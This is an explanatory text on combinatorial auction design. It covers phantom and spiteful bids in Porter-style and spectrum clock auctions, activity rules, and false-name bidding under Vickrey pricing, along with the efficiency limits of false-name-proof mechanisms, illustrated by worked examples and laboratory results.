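David Porter and colleagues introduced the older design in 2003. Kagel, Lien and Milgrom (2010) explain that a bidder in this auction commits to buy any bundle it names at the current prices, and that the commitment remains binding after the round ends. After each round the auctioneer searches all the offers made so far for the combination with the highest total, so an offer that was losing can later win. Suppose one bidder offers 5 for $A$, another offers 5 for $B$, and a third offers 11 for the pair. The third bidder is ahead until the second raises its offer for $B$ to 7. The two separate offers then total 12, and the first bidder wins $A$ with its original offer. Winners pay what they offered. Porter and colleagues reported full efficiency in 23 of 25 laboratory trials and 99 percent in the other two, but nobody can replicate these results because detailed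 information about the bidders' values is unavailable.

Ausubel, Cramton and Milgrom proposed the newer design in 2006, and governments have since used it to sell spectrum in the United Kingdom, Ireland, Austria, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada and elsewhere. Cramton was describing this auction when he promised easy participation. It also begins with a clock phase, in which prices rise. Bidders can then improve their earlier offers and add offers for other bundles in a sealed "supplementary" round. The auctioneer picks the best combination of offers from both phases and charges Vickrey prices, raising them where necessary to reach the core.

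| | Porter auction (2003) | Spectrum clock auction (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Final step | Bidding stops at the current prices | One sealed round of further offers |
| Winners pay | Their own offers | Vickrey prices, adjusted to reach the core |
| What bidders learn along the way | The price of each item and, in some versions, whether they are provisionally winning | The price in each frequency band and usually the total demand for it |
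| How a phantom bid can raise a rival's price | It pushes up the item's price for everyone | It enters the calculation of the rival's Vickrey price |

### Pushing up the price of someone else's item

Prices in the Porter auction belong to items, so a bid on an item can make it dearer for everyone. (Some other ascending auctions, such as iBundle, quote each bidder its own price for each bundle, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Price Combinatorial Auctions*. There, a bid on one item does not automatically raise the price that a rival faces.)

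Suppose there are six items, $A$ to $F$. Local bidder 1 wants $ABC$, local bidder 2 wants $DEF$, and a global bidder wants all six. The global bidder has the provisionally winning offer, and each item now costs 45. Local bidder 1 offers 135 for $ABC$, while local bidder 2 sits out the round, hoping that bidder 1 will pay most of what it takes to outbid the global bidder. This is the threshold problem again. An item's price rises by 5 if two bidders name it, or if one names it while another's provisionally winning offer includes it. So $A$, $B$ and $C$ go up to 50, while $D$, $E$ and $F$ stay at 45.

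Now suppose bidder 1 also bids 45 on $D$ alone, which it does not want. The price of $D$ also rises to 50, so waiting becomes more expensive for bidder 2, which will have to offer 140 for $DEF$ instead of 135 when it returns. A higher offer from bidder 2 would help bidder 1 beat the global bidder. The bid on $D$ is unlikely to win, because the auctioneer could accept it only together with other bidders' offers that leave $D$ out, and nobody has much reason to bid on $ABCEF$.

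The tactic is safer in an ascending auction than in a sealed one because bidders can watch the prices. Bidder 1 can see whether its rivals are still competing and, if the auctioneer reports provisional winners, whether its bid on $D$ is about to win. It cannot withdraw that bid, because old offers stay in force, but it can bid on $ABC$ at the latest prices. Since it can win only one of its offers, the larger bid on $ABC$ will usually displace the bid on $D$. The risk of winning $D$ is greatest when the others stop bidding early, because an offer made at a low price is then more likely to win.

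### How laboratory bidders used worthless items

Kagel, Lien and Milgrom (2014), in *Ascending prices and package bidding*, tested a version of the Porter auction on students at Ohio State University. They ran 132 auctions of four items and 226 of six, each with two local bidders and one global bidder. In the six-item auctions, one local bidder valued only $A$, $B$ and $C$, the other valued only $D$, $E$ and $F$, and the global bidder valued all six. The four-item auctions left out $C$ and $F$. Every bidder had to pay a fixed shipping cost, which made it cheaper per item to buy several. Bidders knew which items the others might want but saw only their own values.

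The bidders had training and software support. They attended three sessions of about two and a half hours each, the first for training, and those who completed all three earned more than \$100 on average. The software listed every possible bundle with its current cost and profit, and privately showed bidders whether they were provisionally winning. An auction ended only after two consecutive rounds without new bids.

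Local bidders bid on worthless items often, and almost always got away with it.

| Local bidders' offers | How often they included a worthless item |
|---|---|
| All offers | 37.0% |
| Offers from round 11 onwards | 8.6% |
| Provisionally winning offers | 10.5% |
| Winning packages at the end | 3 of 572 |

Bidders varied widely in how often they bid on worthless items. Of 58 bidders, 15 included such items in at least 40 percent of their local offers, while 19 did so in at most 5 percent, and 11 of those 19 never did.

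Kagel and colleagues credit these bids with helping the auctions, mainly by keeping them from ending too soon. In 28 of the 358 auctions, bidding ended within ten rounds, typically because the bidders had held back from competing. On average, an early ending reduced efficiency by about 10 points, from 91.8 to 81.9 percent, on a scale where a random allocation scores 0 and the best one scores 100. Revenue, measured as a percentage of the lowest revenue in the core, fell by 52 points. Bidders' combined profits rose to 62 percent of the value of the efficient allocation, compared with an overall average of 21 percent. In 76.4 percent of the longer auctions, at least one local bidder bid in the first ten rounds on an item that was worthless to that bidder, compared with 46.4 percent of the auctions that ended early. Kagel and colleagues estimate that such a bid lowered the probability of an early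 ending by 0.10.

That estimate probably overstates the effect. The auctions that ended early lasted about seven rounds on average, the last two without bids, so bidders had only about five rounds in which to bid on a worthless item, not ten. As a crude check, if such a bid was equally likely in every round, the frequency in the longer auctions implies that about 53 percent of the short ones would contain at least one, not far above the 46 percent observed. One group of participants also accounts for 18 of the 28 early endings. Near the end of that group's training, a student announced that bidders with low values might as well drop out early to help the others, and Kagel and colleagues think this remark started the pattern. Bidders who had more or less agreed to go easy on one another would also have been less likely to push up each other's prices.

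A local bidder who bid on worthless items earned an additional profit of 1.4 percent of the value of the efficient allocation, which is large compared with the local bidders' average of 5.7 percent. The gain came from winning more often, by 11 percentage points, not from earning more per win. The other local bidder's profit did not change significantly, and the global bidder's seemed to fall, though the evidence is weaker ($p=0.11$). These results fit the idea that phantom bids help the local bidders beat the global one, but not the idea that one local bidder gains at the other's expense, as happened under the core payment rules in the last section. However, the regressions don't control for the bidder's own values, so bidders with high values may have stayed in longer and had more opportunities to place such bids.

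There was little evidence of the threshold problem itself. Losing local bidders passed up a profitable bid in 9.7 percent of cases with four items and 21.4 percent with six. Losing global bidders, who have no one else to leave the cost to, did so more often, in 17.7 and 36.5 percent of cases. Kagel and colleagues suggest that bids on worthless items may help explain why many experiments find less of the threshold problem than theory predicts.

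### Strategy or mistake?

The same bids could also be mistakes. The auction was complicated, and at the opening price of 5, an unwanted item added almost nothing to the cost of an otherwise attractive bundle. As prices rose, careless bidders would notice the waste and drop the unwanted items. This could explain, without any strategy, why the share of such bids fell from 37 to under 9 percent. The large differences between bidders could mean that some understood the auction and others did not.

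Work on how people choose bundles gives the skeptic some support. Scheffel, Ziegler and Bichler (2012) compared several auction formats in the laboratory and found that efficiency losses came mainly from how bidders preselected bundles, rather than from their strategies. Their experiment allowed bids on worthless items, but Kagel and colleagues found no report of such bids on a large scale in it or in the others they reviewed. Kagel and colleagues suggest that the other experimenters may have ruled out such bids or not counted them.

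Other details make error a less likely explanation. To prevent this confusion, the software displayed the profit from each bundle and automatically ticked the bundles that contained only items of value to a local bidder. The same participants also paid close attention to profit in their other choices. In rounds when they bid, local bidders included their most profitable bundle about 80 percent of the time with six items and about 90 percent with four. Parking doesn't explain the bids either, because this auction had no activity rules, so bidders could skip a round without losing any bidding rights.

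Strategy seems the better explanation for the 15 heavy users, and for bids on someone else's item alone, which no bidder looking at its profit could mistake for a bargain. Either strategy or confusion could explain early offers that added an unwanted item to a wanted bundle, and the published percentages do not separate the two kinds of bid. Timing would provide a more direct test. A bidder trying to prompt the other local bidder to bid should bid on that bidder's items when their prices have stalled, while a confused bidder has no reason to wait until then.

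There is less laboratory evidence on this point for the spectrum clock auction. Kagel and colleagues cite an experiment by Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf (2013) on a two-stage auction with core payments, in which participants bid on very few bundles and efficiency was significantly lower than in auctions without package bids. Participants who struggle to bid on the bundles they want may not bid on unwanted ones as well. Spectrum bidders, however, hire advisers and have months to prepare.

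### What activity rules are for

If bidders could stay silent until the end of the clock phase, the earlier prices would give no information. Spectrum regulators therefore use activity rules, which make a bidder's later options depend on its earlier bids. *Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* (Janssen and Karamychev, 2013) describes two such rules that several European auctions have combined.

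The simpler rule uses eligibility points. Each block of spectrum carries a number of points, and a bidder cannot bid on a bundle with more points than its bundle in the previous round. This prevents a bidder from feigning a small demand at first and revealing a larger one later. It does not prevent a bidder from feigning a large demand, and it encourages parking, because a bidder can keep its points by bidding on blocks it does not want.

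The second rule, the relative cap, limits offers in the supplementary round. Suppose that in the last clock round a bidder chose one block in each of two bands when a second block in band 1 would have cost 7 more. This choice implies that the second block was worth no more than 7 to the bidder, so its offer for the larger bundle may not exceed its offer for the smaller one by more than 7. If the bidder had too few points to bid for a bundle in that round, the same reasoning applies to the round in which it gave up the points it needed.

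The relative cap stops a bidder from claiming a huge value for a bundle that it turned down at a modest price. But the cap sets only an upper limit. A bidder that turns down a bundle at a given price may value it at slightly less than that price or have no use for it. The bidder can therefore offer up to the cap for a bundle that is worthless to it without contradicting its earlier bids.

### Phantom bids in the supplementary round

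An example from Janssen and Karamychev shows how bidders can use this freedom. Three identical bidders compete for three blocks in band 1 and three in band 2, and each may win at most three blocks in total. The package $(2,1)$ contains two blocks in band 1 and one in band 2. Each bidder values $(1,1)$ at 40, $(2,1)$ at 46.5 and $(1,2)$ at 50, and has no use for $(3,0)$ or $(0,3)$. If all three bid truthfully in the clock phase, they start with $(1,2)$ at prices of 1 and 4, switch to $(2,1)$, and then drop to $(1,1)$ when prices reach 7 and 5, at which point total demand equals supply.

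In the supplementary round, each bidder may offer any amount $b$ for $(1,1)$. The relative cap limits its other offers.

| Bundle | True value | Highest offer the cap allows |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 40 | $b$, with no limit |
| $(2,1)$ | 46.5 | $b+7$ |
| $(1,2)$ | 50 | $b+11$ |
| $(3,0)$ | 0 | $b+9$ |
| $(0,3)$ | 0 | $b+14$ |

Each bidder can work out from the caps how much it needs to offer for $(1,1)$ to be certain of winning it. Two rivals compete hardest by offering as much as they are allowed for $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$. Together, those offers exceed their two offers for $(1,1)$ by $9+14=23$, so a bidder who offers 23 for $(1,1)$ cannot lose it. Janssen and Karamychev call this a knock-out bid. Since $(1,1)$ is worth 40, every bidder can afford to make one.

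Once all three have done so, each can make the highest permitted offers for the two worthless bundles without risk of winning them. These offers don't benefit the bidder who makes them, but they raise what the other two pay. Each bidder's price for $(1,1)$ is the highest total its two rivals offer for all six blocks, minus their offers for the two blocks each of them wins.

| What all three bidders do | Price each pays for $(1,1)$ | Profit of each |
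|---|---|---|
| Add no offers after the clock phase | 5 | 35 |
| Offer their true values | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| Offer the most allowed, but only for bundles they want | 18 | 22 |
| Offer the most allowed for the worthless bundles too | 23 | 17 |
| Also keep the clock phase going for longer | at least 39 | at most 1 |

The last row shows the result when bidders also feign demand in the clock phase. A bidder that keeps asking for $(2,1)$ after it has become too expensive loosens its own caps, because under the rule its bids count as willingness to pay the higher price. In the example, the bidders continue until the price in band 1 reaches 13, which raises the caps on $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ to 21 and 20 above $b$. Each bidder gains by doing this whatever the others do, but when they all do it they lose almost all their profit. The clock prices then no longer show what the additional blocks are worth,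 which the clock phase was meant to reveal.

Bidders in a sealed Vickrey auction can affect one another's prices in the same way, but their bids aren't capped, so a bidder can't work out a knock-out bid and can never be sure that its phantom bids will lose. In the spectrum clock auction, the rules meant to discipline bidders make phantom bids safe. Janssen and Karamychev show more generally that if every bidder's knock-out bid is no higher than its value for the bundle it chose in the last clock round, then repeatedly discarding dominated strategies leads each bidder to make at least its knock-out bid and to raise its offers for other bundles to the cap wherever they affect a rival's price.

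### How much the argument assumes

Under Vickrey pricing, a losing phantom bid doesn't reduce what the bidder pays, so Janssen and Karamychev assume that bidders are mildly spiteful. A bidder cares first about its own profit, but when two strategies give it the same profit, it prefers the one that makes its rivals pay more. Janssen and Karamychev offer two reasons why a telecom company might have this preference. A rival that pays more for its licences may find it harder to borrow for its network. Managers also look bad if a competitor gets similar spectrum for less, since outsiders can judge a bidding team only by comparing what each company won and paid.

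Levin and Skrzypacz, in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?* (2014), attribute the weakness to the auction's design. It separates who wins from what they pay, so it asks bidders to make decisions that cannot affect their own outcome. When a bidder is indifferent between truthful and exaggerated bids, a little spite is enough to make them exaggerate. The paper's model has a single kind of good and smoothly falling demand, so the problem does not depend on complicated bundles. In some equilibria of this model bidders overstate their demand, and in others they understate it.

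A second assumption is that bidders know each other's values, which Janssen and Karamychev describe as a drastic simplification. They defend it as an extreme version of a market where companies use the same technology and can estimate each other's values fairly well. They relax another assumption, that bidders see each other's individual clock bids. If bidders see only total demand, they must allow for all the ways their rivals might have produced it, and the safe bid in the example rises from 23 to 29. With more rounds, or no information about total demand, the number of cases soon becomes unmanageable. Austria withheld total demand in 2010 and told bidders only which prices had gone up.

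The plan also relies on rivals to protect themselves. Suppose bidders 1 and 2 follow it and offer 23 for $(1,1)$, 30 for $(2,1)$, 34 for $(1,2)$, 32 for $(3,0)$ and 37 for $(0,3)$. If bidder 3 offers its true values, everyone still wins $(1,1)$, because bidder 3's offer of 40 is well above the 23 it needs. But bidder 3 pays 23 for the bundle, while bidders 1 and 2, who feigned demand, pay only 17.5 each.

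Suppose instead that bidder 3 makes no new offers and relies on its clock bids, the highest of which were 12 for $(1,1)$ and 17 for $(2,1)$. The three offers for $(1,1)$ total 58, while the phantom bids for $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ total 69. Bidders 1 and 2 therefore win six blocks that are useless to them and pay 14 and 19, while bidder 3 wins nothing. The total value of the allocation falls from 120 to zero. A bidder who plans to feign demand therefore has to be confident that every rival will bid enough to stop it from winning.

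Spiteful bidding is also possible without bids on worthless bundles. Janssen and Karamychev add a budget of 35 to the same example, with the clock phase prolonged as before. A cautious bidder offers 35 for $(1,1)$ and 40 for each of the two larger bundles it wants. If all three bidders do this, each pays only 10. One of them can then lower its offers for $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$ to 23 and 36, which raises each rival's payment to 22 and leaves its own at 10. If all three try this, two of them win larger bundles at 36 and 40, over budget, and the third gets nothing. Each bidder values every bundle it bids on, so a ban on phantom bids would not prevent any of these bids.

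### What is known about real spectrum auctions

Regulators have chosen this format partly because they expect it to discourage such tactics. Ireland's regulator, for example, repeated its consultants' view that second-price payments encourage straightforward bidding. The motive for spite has some support outside theory. Janssen and Karamychev cite a 2012 document from Ofcom, the British regulator, as confirmation that companies are likely to care about what other winners pay.

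Evidence that companies acted on that motive is harder to find. Switzerland's 2012 auction is suggestive, because its winners paid quite unequal amounts for similar spectrum. Janssen and Karamychev use it to explain why managers might worry about rivals' prices, but do not claim that anyone made phantom bids. Unequal payments alone could not prove phantom bidding, since honest bidding can also produce them. In the three-bidder example, suppose everyone bids truthfully but bidder 3 has no use for more than $(1,1)$. All three still win $(1,1)$, but bidder 3 pays 16.5, because its rivals have a use for the blocks it takes, while each of the others pays 10.

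To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need the losing bids and some evidence of what the bundles were worth to the companies that bid on them. Many bids for very large bundles would not be enough, because an operator may really want as much spectrum as it can get. Cramton's report of parking is stronger evidence of feigned demand in real auctions, but any increase in rivals' prices from parking may be only a side effect.

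## Vickrey pricing and bidders with several names

The phantom bids that have raised a bidder's profit so far all relied on a payment rule that lets the bidder's own offers affect what it pays. Vickrey pricing does not, so a bidder cannot gain from a phantom bid unless it can bid under two names.

### One bidder, one name

The proof uses the winning threshold $t_i(K)$, which is also the Vickrey price of the bundle $K$.

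1. Since the threshold depends only on the others' bids, bidder $i$ faces a fixed price list, with one price for each bundle.
2. If bidder $i$ gets $K$, the bids total $b_i(K)+W(N\setminus\{i\},M\setminus K)$. By the definition of the threshold, this equals $b_i(K)-t_i(K)+W(N\setminus\{i\},M)$. The last term is the same for every $K$, so the auctioneer gives bidder $i$ the bundle with the largest $b_i(K)-t_i(K)$.
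3. If the bid is truthful, that bundle is also the one with the largest profit on the price list. Any other bid wins something from the same list at the same prices, so it cannot earn more.

According to *Optimal Shill Bidding in the VCG Mechanism* (Sher 2008), a truthful bidder in effect asks the auction to buy the best bundle on its behalf.

Under Vickrey pricing, a bidder who wants only $A$ but wins the pair pays the price of $A$ plus whatever the others offer for $B$. A phantom bid on the pair can therefore win only a bundle that is worth no more to the bidder than $A$ and costs at least as much. In the earlier case where $A$ is worth 12 to bidder 1 and its threshold is either 4 or 10, a single truthful bid of 12 wins $A$ at the threshold either way, a result that required a phantom bid under the other rules.

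### Winners who pay nothing

The price of this protection can be the seller's entire revenue. Suppose bidder 1 bids 1 for $A$, bidder 2 bids 1 for $B$, and bidder 3 bids 1 for the pair. The local bidders win, and bidder 1's price is

$$t_1(A)=W(\{2,3\},AB)-W(\{2,3\},B)=1-1=0.$$

Bidder 2 also pays nothing. Either local bid alone matches bidder 3's offer, so removing one local bidder would not increase the total value of the others' winning bids. The seller therefore gives away two goods for which bidder 3 had offered 1. Core pricing, the usual remedy in practice, would collect 1 here.

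Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would have paid 1. Bidder 2's participation therefore cuts both bidder 1's price and the seller's revenue from 1 to 0. If nobody else wants $B$, bidder 1 has a reason to bid on it under an invented name.

### A second name for the unwanted good

Suppose $A$ is worth 0.6 to bidder 1, $B$ is worth nothing to it, and the only other bid is bidder 3's bid of 1 for the pair. Under one name, bidder 1 would have to pay 1 for $A$, so it does best to lose. Instead, it registers under two names and bids 1 on $A$ with one and 1 on $B$ with the other. The auctioneer now has the same three bids as before and gives bidder 1 both goods for nothing. Bidder 1 earns 0.6 and leaves $B$ idle. The total value falls from 1 to 0.6, and the seller loses the 0.6 that bidder 3 would have paid if bidder 1 had bid honestly.

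The bid on $B$ is a phantom bid that lowers the price of $A$, and the bid on $A$ is an overbid that lowers the price of $B$. If the names bid $x$ on $A$ and $y$ on $B$, where neither bid is above 1 and their sum is more than 1, they pay $1-y$ for $A$ and $1-x$ for $B$. If the first name bid the true value of 0.6 on $A$, the second name would pay 0.4 and bidder 1's profit would be only 0.2.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call bids of this kind false-name bids. They had internet auctions in mind, where creating a new identity takes only an email address. Sher uses the older word "shill" and points out that the problem can arise wherever bidders who look independent act for one decision-maker, online or not.

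False names can also help a bidder who wants everything it wins. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, a bidder values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival bids 12 for the pair. Under one name, the bidder wins both goods for 12. Under two names, each bidding 7 on one good, it pays 5 for each. The seller receives 10 instead of 12, but the goods still go to the bidder who values them most.

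A bidder who wants the two goods only together can also gain by splitting its bid. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) describes a bidder who values the pair at 1 and faces a rival's bid of 0.8 for the pair. Under one name, it pays 0.8. If it instead uses two names, each bidding 0.5 on a different good, each name pays 0.3, for a total of 0.6. Each bid on its own fails the test for a simple bid, because one good alone is worthless to the bidder, but together the two names ask for exactly what it wants. This bidder has lied about how many bidders there are, whereas the bidder with no use for $B$ has also lied about which goods it wants.

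### The cheapest set of names

Sher works out the best use of false names for a bidder who knows everyone else's bids. Let $w(L)$ be the most that the other bidders offer for a bundle $L$. A bidder who wants to win $K$ divides it into parts $P_1,P_2,\dots$ and has a separate name bid on each part. If every name bids high enough, the names together pay

$$\sum_j\big[w((M\setminus K)\cup P_j)-w(M\setminus K)\big].$$

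The bidder then chooses the division with the smallest sum. In the example with $A$ worth 0.6, the others offer nothing for either good alone and 1 for the pair. Winning $A$ alone costs $1-0=1$. Winning the pair under one name also costs 1, but under two names it costs $0+0=0$, so the pair is cheaper than $A$ alone. This can never happen with one name, which is why free disposal did not help bidder 1 in the proof above.

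The best number of names depends on the rivals' bids. If the goods are substitutes for the rivals, one truthful name is best. If they are complements, a separate name for each good is best, and the bidder can win everything for free exactly when the rivals offer nothing for any single good. In mixed cases, the best number can lie in between. Suppose the rivals offer 3 for $A$, 3 for $B$, 1 for $C$, 4 for any two of the goods and 6 for all three. To win everything, the bidder pays 6 with one name, 7 with three names, and 5 with two names, one for $A$ and $B$ and the other for $C$. Finding the best way to divide the goods among names is NP-hard in general, which may protect sellers a little, although the auctioneer's winner determination problem is also NP-hard.

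Checking identities would not stop collusion between real bidders. Two local bidders who value their goods at only 0.4 each can both bid 1 and win, paying nothing, against a bid of 1 for the pair of goods. Yokoo and colleagues treat false-name bidding as a restricted form of collusion that is easier to carry out, since the bidder has nobody to persuade.

### When a second name backfires

Sher's bidder knows the rival bids, but a real bidder has to guess them, and using a second name can cost it money if the guess is wrong. Sher proves that once false names are possible, no strategy under Vickrey pricing is best against all possible rival bids. Truthful bidding sometimes does worse than bidding under false names, but no set of false names always does at least as well as truthful bidding and sometimes better.

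Gafni and colleagues ask when honest bidding is still a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. In their model, the seller offers two identical goods, and each bidder wants either one or both. Bidding under false names is risky because a rival may want only one good. Suppose bidder 1 has a single honest rival, who bids either 1 for both goods or 0.5 for one. The table shows bidder 1's profit from bidding honestly and from using two names that each bid 1 for one good.

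| Bidder 1's demand | Rival's bid | Profit under one honest name | Profit under two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good, worth 1 | 1 for both goods | 0 | 1 |
| One good, worth 1 | 0.5 for one good | 1 | 0 |
| Both goods, worth 2 | 1 for both goods | 1 | 2 |
| Both goods, worth 2 | 0.5 for one good | 1.5 | 1 |

If the rival wants both goods, each name lowers the other's price, but if the rival wants only one, each name pays the 0.5 that the rival would have paid. A bidder who wants one good gains 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so using two names is profitable only if the rival is more likely than not to want both. A bidder who wants both goods gains 1 or loses 0.5, so it breaks even when the rival wants one good with probability 2/3.

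Gafni and colleagues prove that these two figures hold for every distribution of values when there are two bidders. Honest bidding is an equilibrium if each bidder wants one good with a probability of at least 2/3, and a probability of 1/2 is enough to deter a bidder who would have to feign interest in the second good. With three or more bidders, no threshold works for every distribution. The thresholds they computed for several common distributions were well below 1 but rose with the number of bidders. This is surprising, because more competition seems to leave less room for such tricks.

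### Names that win and disappear

A bidder can avoid paying for the unwanted good by abandoning the name that won it. Guo and Conitzer (2012), in *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal*, give an example in which false names are useless without this step. Bidder 1 bids 4 for the pair, bidder 2 bids 2 for $B$, and bidder 3 wants only $A$, worth 1 to it. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 wins the pair, because the other two bids total only 3. If bidder 3 adds a second name that bids 4 on $B$, its two names win with a total of 5. The first name pays nothing for $A$, and the second owes 3 for $B$. (Guo and Conitzer put this bill at 2, but the Vickrey formula gives 3. The difference doesn't affect the example because the bill is never paid.) Bidder 3 abandons the second name and keeps $A$ for free. $B$ goes unsold, the seller receives nothing, and the total value is 1 instead of 4.

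Deposits and reruns both have drawbacks. A small deposit may not deter a bidder from defaulting under a false name, and a large one may keep honest bidders away. If the seller reruns the auction without the missing name, an honest winner can end up worse off because someone else defaulted. The defaulting bidder may also have learned about its rivals from the first result. It can bid under many names, look at the outcome and withdraw all but the one it likes best.

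Guo and Conitzer therefore look for auctions in which a bidder gains nothing from a false name that later disappears. Such an auction must resist ordinary false names, and an honest bidder must never be better off because another bidder has joined. Vickrey pricing violates the second condition whenever a new bid on $B$ makes $A$ cheaper.

### Why no efficient auction resists false names

Yokoo and colleagues prove that Vickrey pricing cannot be made false-name-proof without giving up efficiency. An auction is false-name-proof if every bidder does best to bid truthfully under one name, whatever the others do. The proof uses only a few two-good auctions, in all of which a rival offers 12 for the pair.

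- Let one bidder value $A$ at 7 and another value $B$ at 7. An efficient auction gives each its good. It would still do so if the first bidder claimed a value just above 5, and it could not then charge more than that claim. So the first bidder must pay no more than 5 even when it reports 7, because otherwise it would lie. The same goes for the other bidder.
- Now let a single bidder value each good at 7 and the pair at 14. An efficient auction gives it both goods. It could also pose as the two bidders above and pay at most 10, so the auction must charge it no more than 10 under one name.
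- Finally, let a single bidder value each good at 5.5 and the pair at 11. An efficient auction gives both goods to the rival. But this bidder can claim to value them at 7 each, win both and pay at most 10, for a profit of 1. It therefore gains by lying, and the auction is not false-name-proof after all.

Nobody in this argument bids on a good it does not want, so the conflict would remain even if bidders never feigned interest.

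Vickrey pricing does resist false names in some markets. Yokoo and colleagues show that it is enough if a group of new bidders never adds more to the total value when more bidders are already there. For groups $Y\subseteq Z$ and any newcomers $L$, the condition reads

$$W(Z\cup L,M)-W(Z,M)\;\le\;W(Y\cup L,M)-W(Y,M).$$

This condition holds when the goods are substitutes for every bidder. It fails in the auction with three bids of 1, where bidder 2 adds nothing if only bidder 3 is present but adds 1 if bidder 1 is there as well. Guo and Conitzer show that a closely related condition on the goods also protects Vickrey pricing from withdrawn names. But sellers mostly want package bids when goods are complements, as with take-off and landing slots, and the protection is missing in those cases.

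### Auctions that give up some efficiency

Several auctions give up some efficiency in allocating the goods in order to be false-name-proof. Like Vickrey pricing, they all offer each bidder a price list that depends only on the others' bids, and give the bidder its best bundle at those prices. For such an auction to be false-name-proof, the total that several names pay must never be less than one name would pay for everything they win.

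The simplest, the Set mechanism, sells all the goods as one lot to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. The Minimal Bundle mechanism gives the winner only the goods it wants and sells the rest, but the price of a bundle is the highest bid any rival makes on an overlapping bundle. Guo and Conitzer's mechanism, maximum marginal value item pricing (MMVIP), prices each good separately, at the most it could add to the value of any rival's bundle.

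Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, propose the Adaptive Reserve Price mechanism for single-minded bidders. It compares the highest bid for all the goods with twice the second-highest bid for a single good. If the bid for all the goods is at least as large, the mechanism sells either all the goods or one good to one bidder. Otherwise it sells the two single goods with the highest bids, and each winner pays at least half of the highest bid for all the goods. A bidder who wins two goods under two names therefore pays at least as much in total as they would have paid for all the goods under one name.

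The familiar example, with bids of 7 for $A$, 6 for $B$ and 10 for the pair, shows how much these designs differ.

| Auction | Result | Total value | Resists false names? | Resists withdrawn names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey pricing | Bidders 1 and 2 pay 4 and 3 | 13 | no | no |
| Set | Bidder 3 pays 7 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Minimal Bundle | Bidder 3 pays 7 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Adaptive Reserve Price | Bidders 1 and 2 pay 5 each | 13 | if bidders are single-minded | no |
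| MMVIP | Nobody buys anything | 0 | yes | yes |

MMVIP sells nothing because bidder 3's bid sets a price of 10 on each good for the local bidders, while their bids set a price of 13 on the pair for bidder 3. But if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods, MMVIP runs a separate second-price auction for each good and is fully efficient.

Adaptive Reserve Price has the best results in the table, but it does less well with other bids. With bids of 6 for $A$, 2 for $B$ and 5 for the pair, it sells $A$ for 5 and leaves $B$ unsold, although bidder 2 would pay 2 for it. It also fails when a bidder uses a second name and then withdraws it. Suppose a bidder values $A$ at 7 and faces only the bid of 10 for the pair. If the bidder uses a second name to bid 7 on $B$, the price of $A$ drops from 10 to 5, and the bidder can then withdraw the second name.

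### How much efficiency a false-name-proof auction must lose

Iwasaki and colleagues show that a false-name-proof auction of $m$ goods cannot guarantee more than a fraction $2/(m+1)$ of the highest possible value if it does not use chance, treats all goods alike, and satisfies a condition that they consider mild. The condition is that a bidder who is winning everything must still win everything when the seller adds a good that only this bidder wants.

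Suppose there are two goods, $A$ and $B$. Bidder 3 offers 10 for the pair, and bidder 1 offers 9.9 for $A$. If $A$ were the only good, the higher bid would have to win, and the mild condition extends this to the pair, so bidder 3 gets both goods. Bidder 2 then offers 4.9 for $B$. If this bid wins $B$, a bid of 9.9 would also win and bidder 2 would pay at most 4.9, since otherwise it would gain by bidding 4.9 instead. With bidder 2 bidding 9.9, bidders 1 and 2 have made matching bids on different goods, so bidder 1 also wins $A$ for at most 4.9.

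But bidder 1 could have invented bidder 2. It would then get both goods for at most 9.8, which is profitable because $A$ alone is worth 9.9 to it. To rule out this phantom bid, the auction must refuse bidder 2. A similar argument rules out a win by bidder 1 alone. Bidder 3 therefore has to win, for a total value of 10, although the other two value the goods at 14.8 together. As the small gaps shrink, the fraction of the achievable value that the auction delivers approaches 2/3. Each further good, with a bidder who offers just under 5 for it, adds nearly 5 to the achievable value and nothing to the value delivered.

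The limit, $2/(m+1)$, is about 18 percent for ten goods. Adaptive Reserve Price reaches it when bidders are single-minded. The Set mechanism guarantees $1/m$, and Minimal Bundle guarantees the same for single-minded bidders but nothing in general. The older Leveled Division Set mechanism, which fixes reserve prices in advance, can also fall to zero, because a lone bidder who bids just below the reserve price wins nothing. These are worst cases, and a typical auction may lose far less.

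If names may also withdraw, the limit falls to $1/m$. In Guo and Conitzer's proof, a global bidder offers 1 for all the goods, and a local bidder offering just under 1 for $A$ loses. Adding bidders for the other goods must not make $A$ cheaper, so the local bidder also loses when every good has a local bidder offering just under 1. The global bidder wins with a value of 1, although the local bidders' values total almost $m$. In the worst case, no auction that resists withdrawn names can improve on selling everything as one lot.

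### From single-minded bidders to all bidders

False-name-proof auctions are much easier to design for single-minded bidders, who want only one bundle. In *False-name-proof Combinatorial Auction Design via Single-minded Decomposition*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues try to extend them to other bidders. They replace a bidder who makes several offers with one single-minded bidder per offer, and use these to calculate the prices the other bidders face. The real bidder then chooses its best bundle at its own prices.

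This method works if prices never fall when a bidder joins, and the resulting auction then also resists withdrawn names. Guo and Conitzer's limit of $1/m$ therefore applies to every such auction that also satisfies the mild condition above. If prices can fall, the method may sell the same good twice, as it does when Zhao and colleagues apply it to Adaptive Reserve Price. Bidder 1 offers 5 for $A$, 3.6 for $B$ and 7 for the pair, bidder 2 offers 5.5 for $A$, and bidder 3 offers 3 for $B$. Bidder 1's best choice is to buy the pair for 6, and bidder 2's is to buy $A$ for 5, so both win $A$.

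### Living with false names

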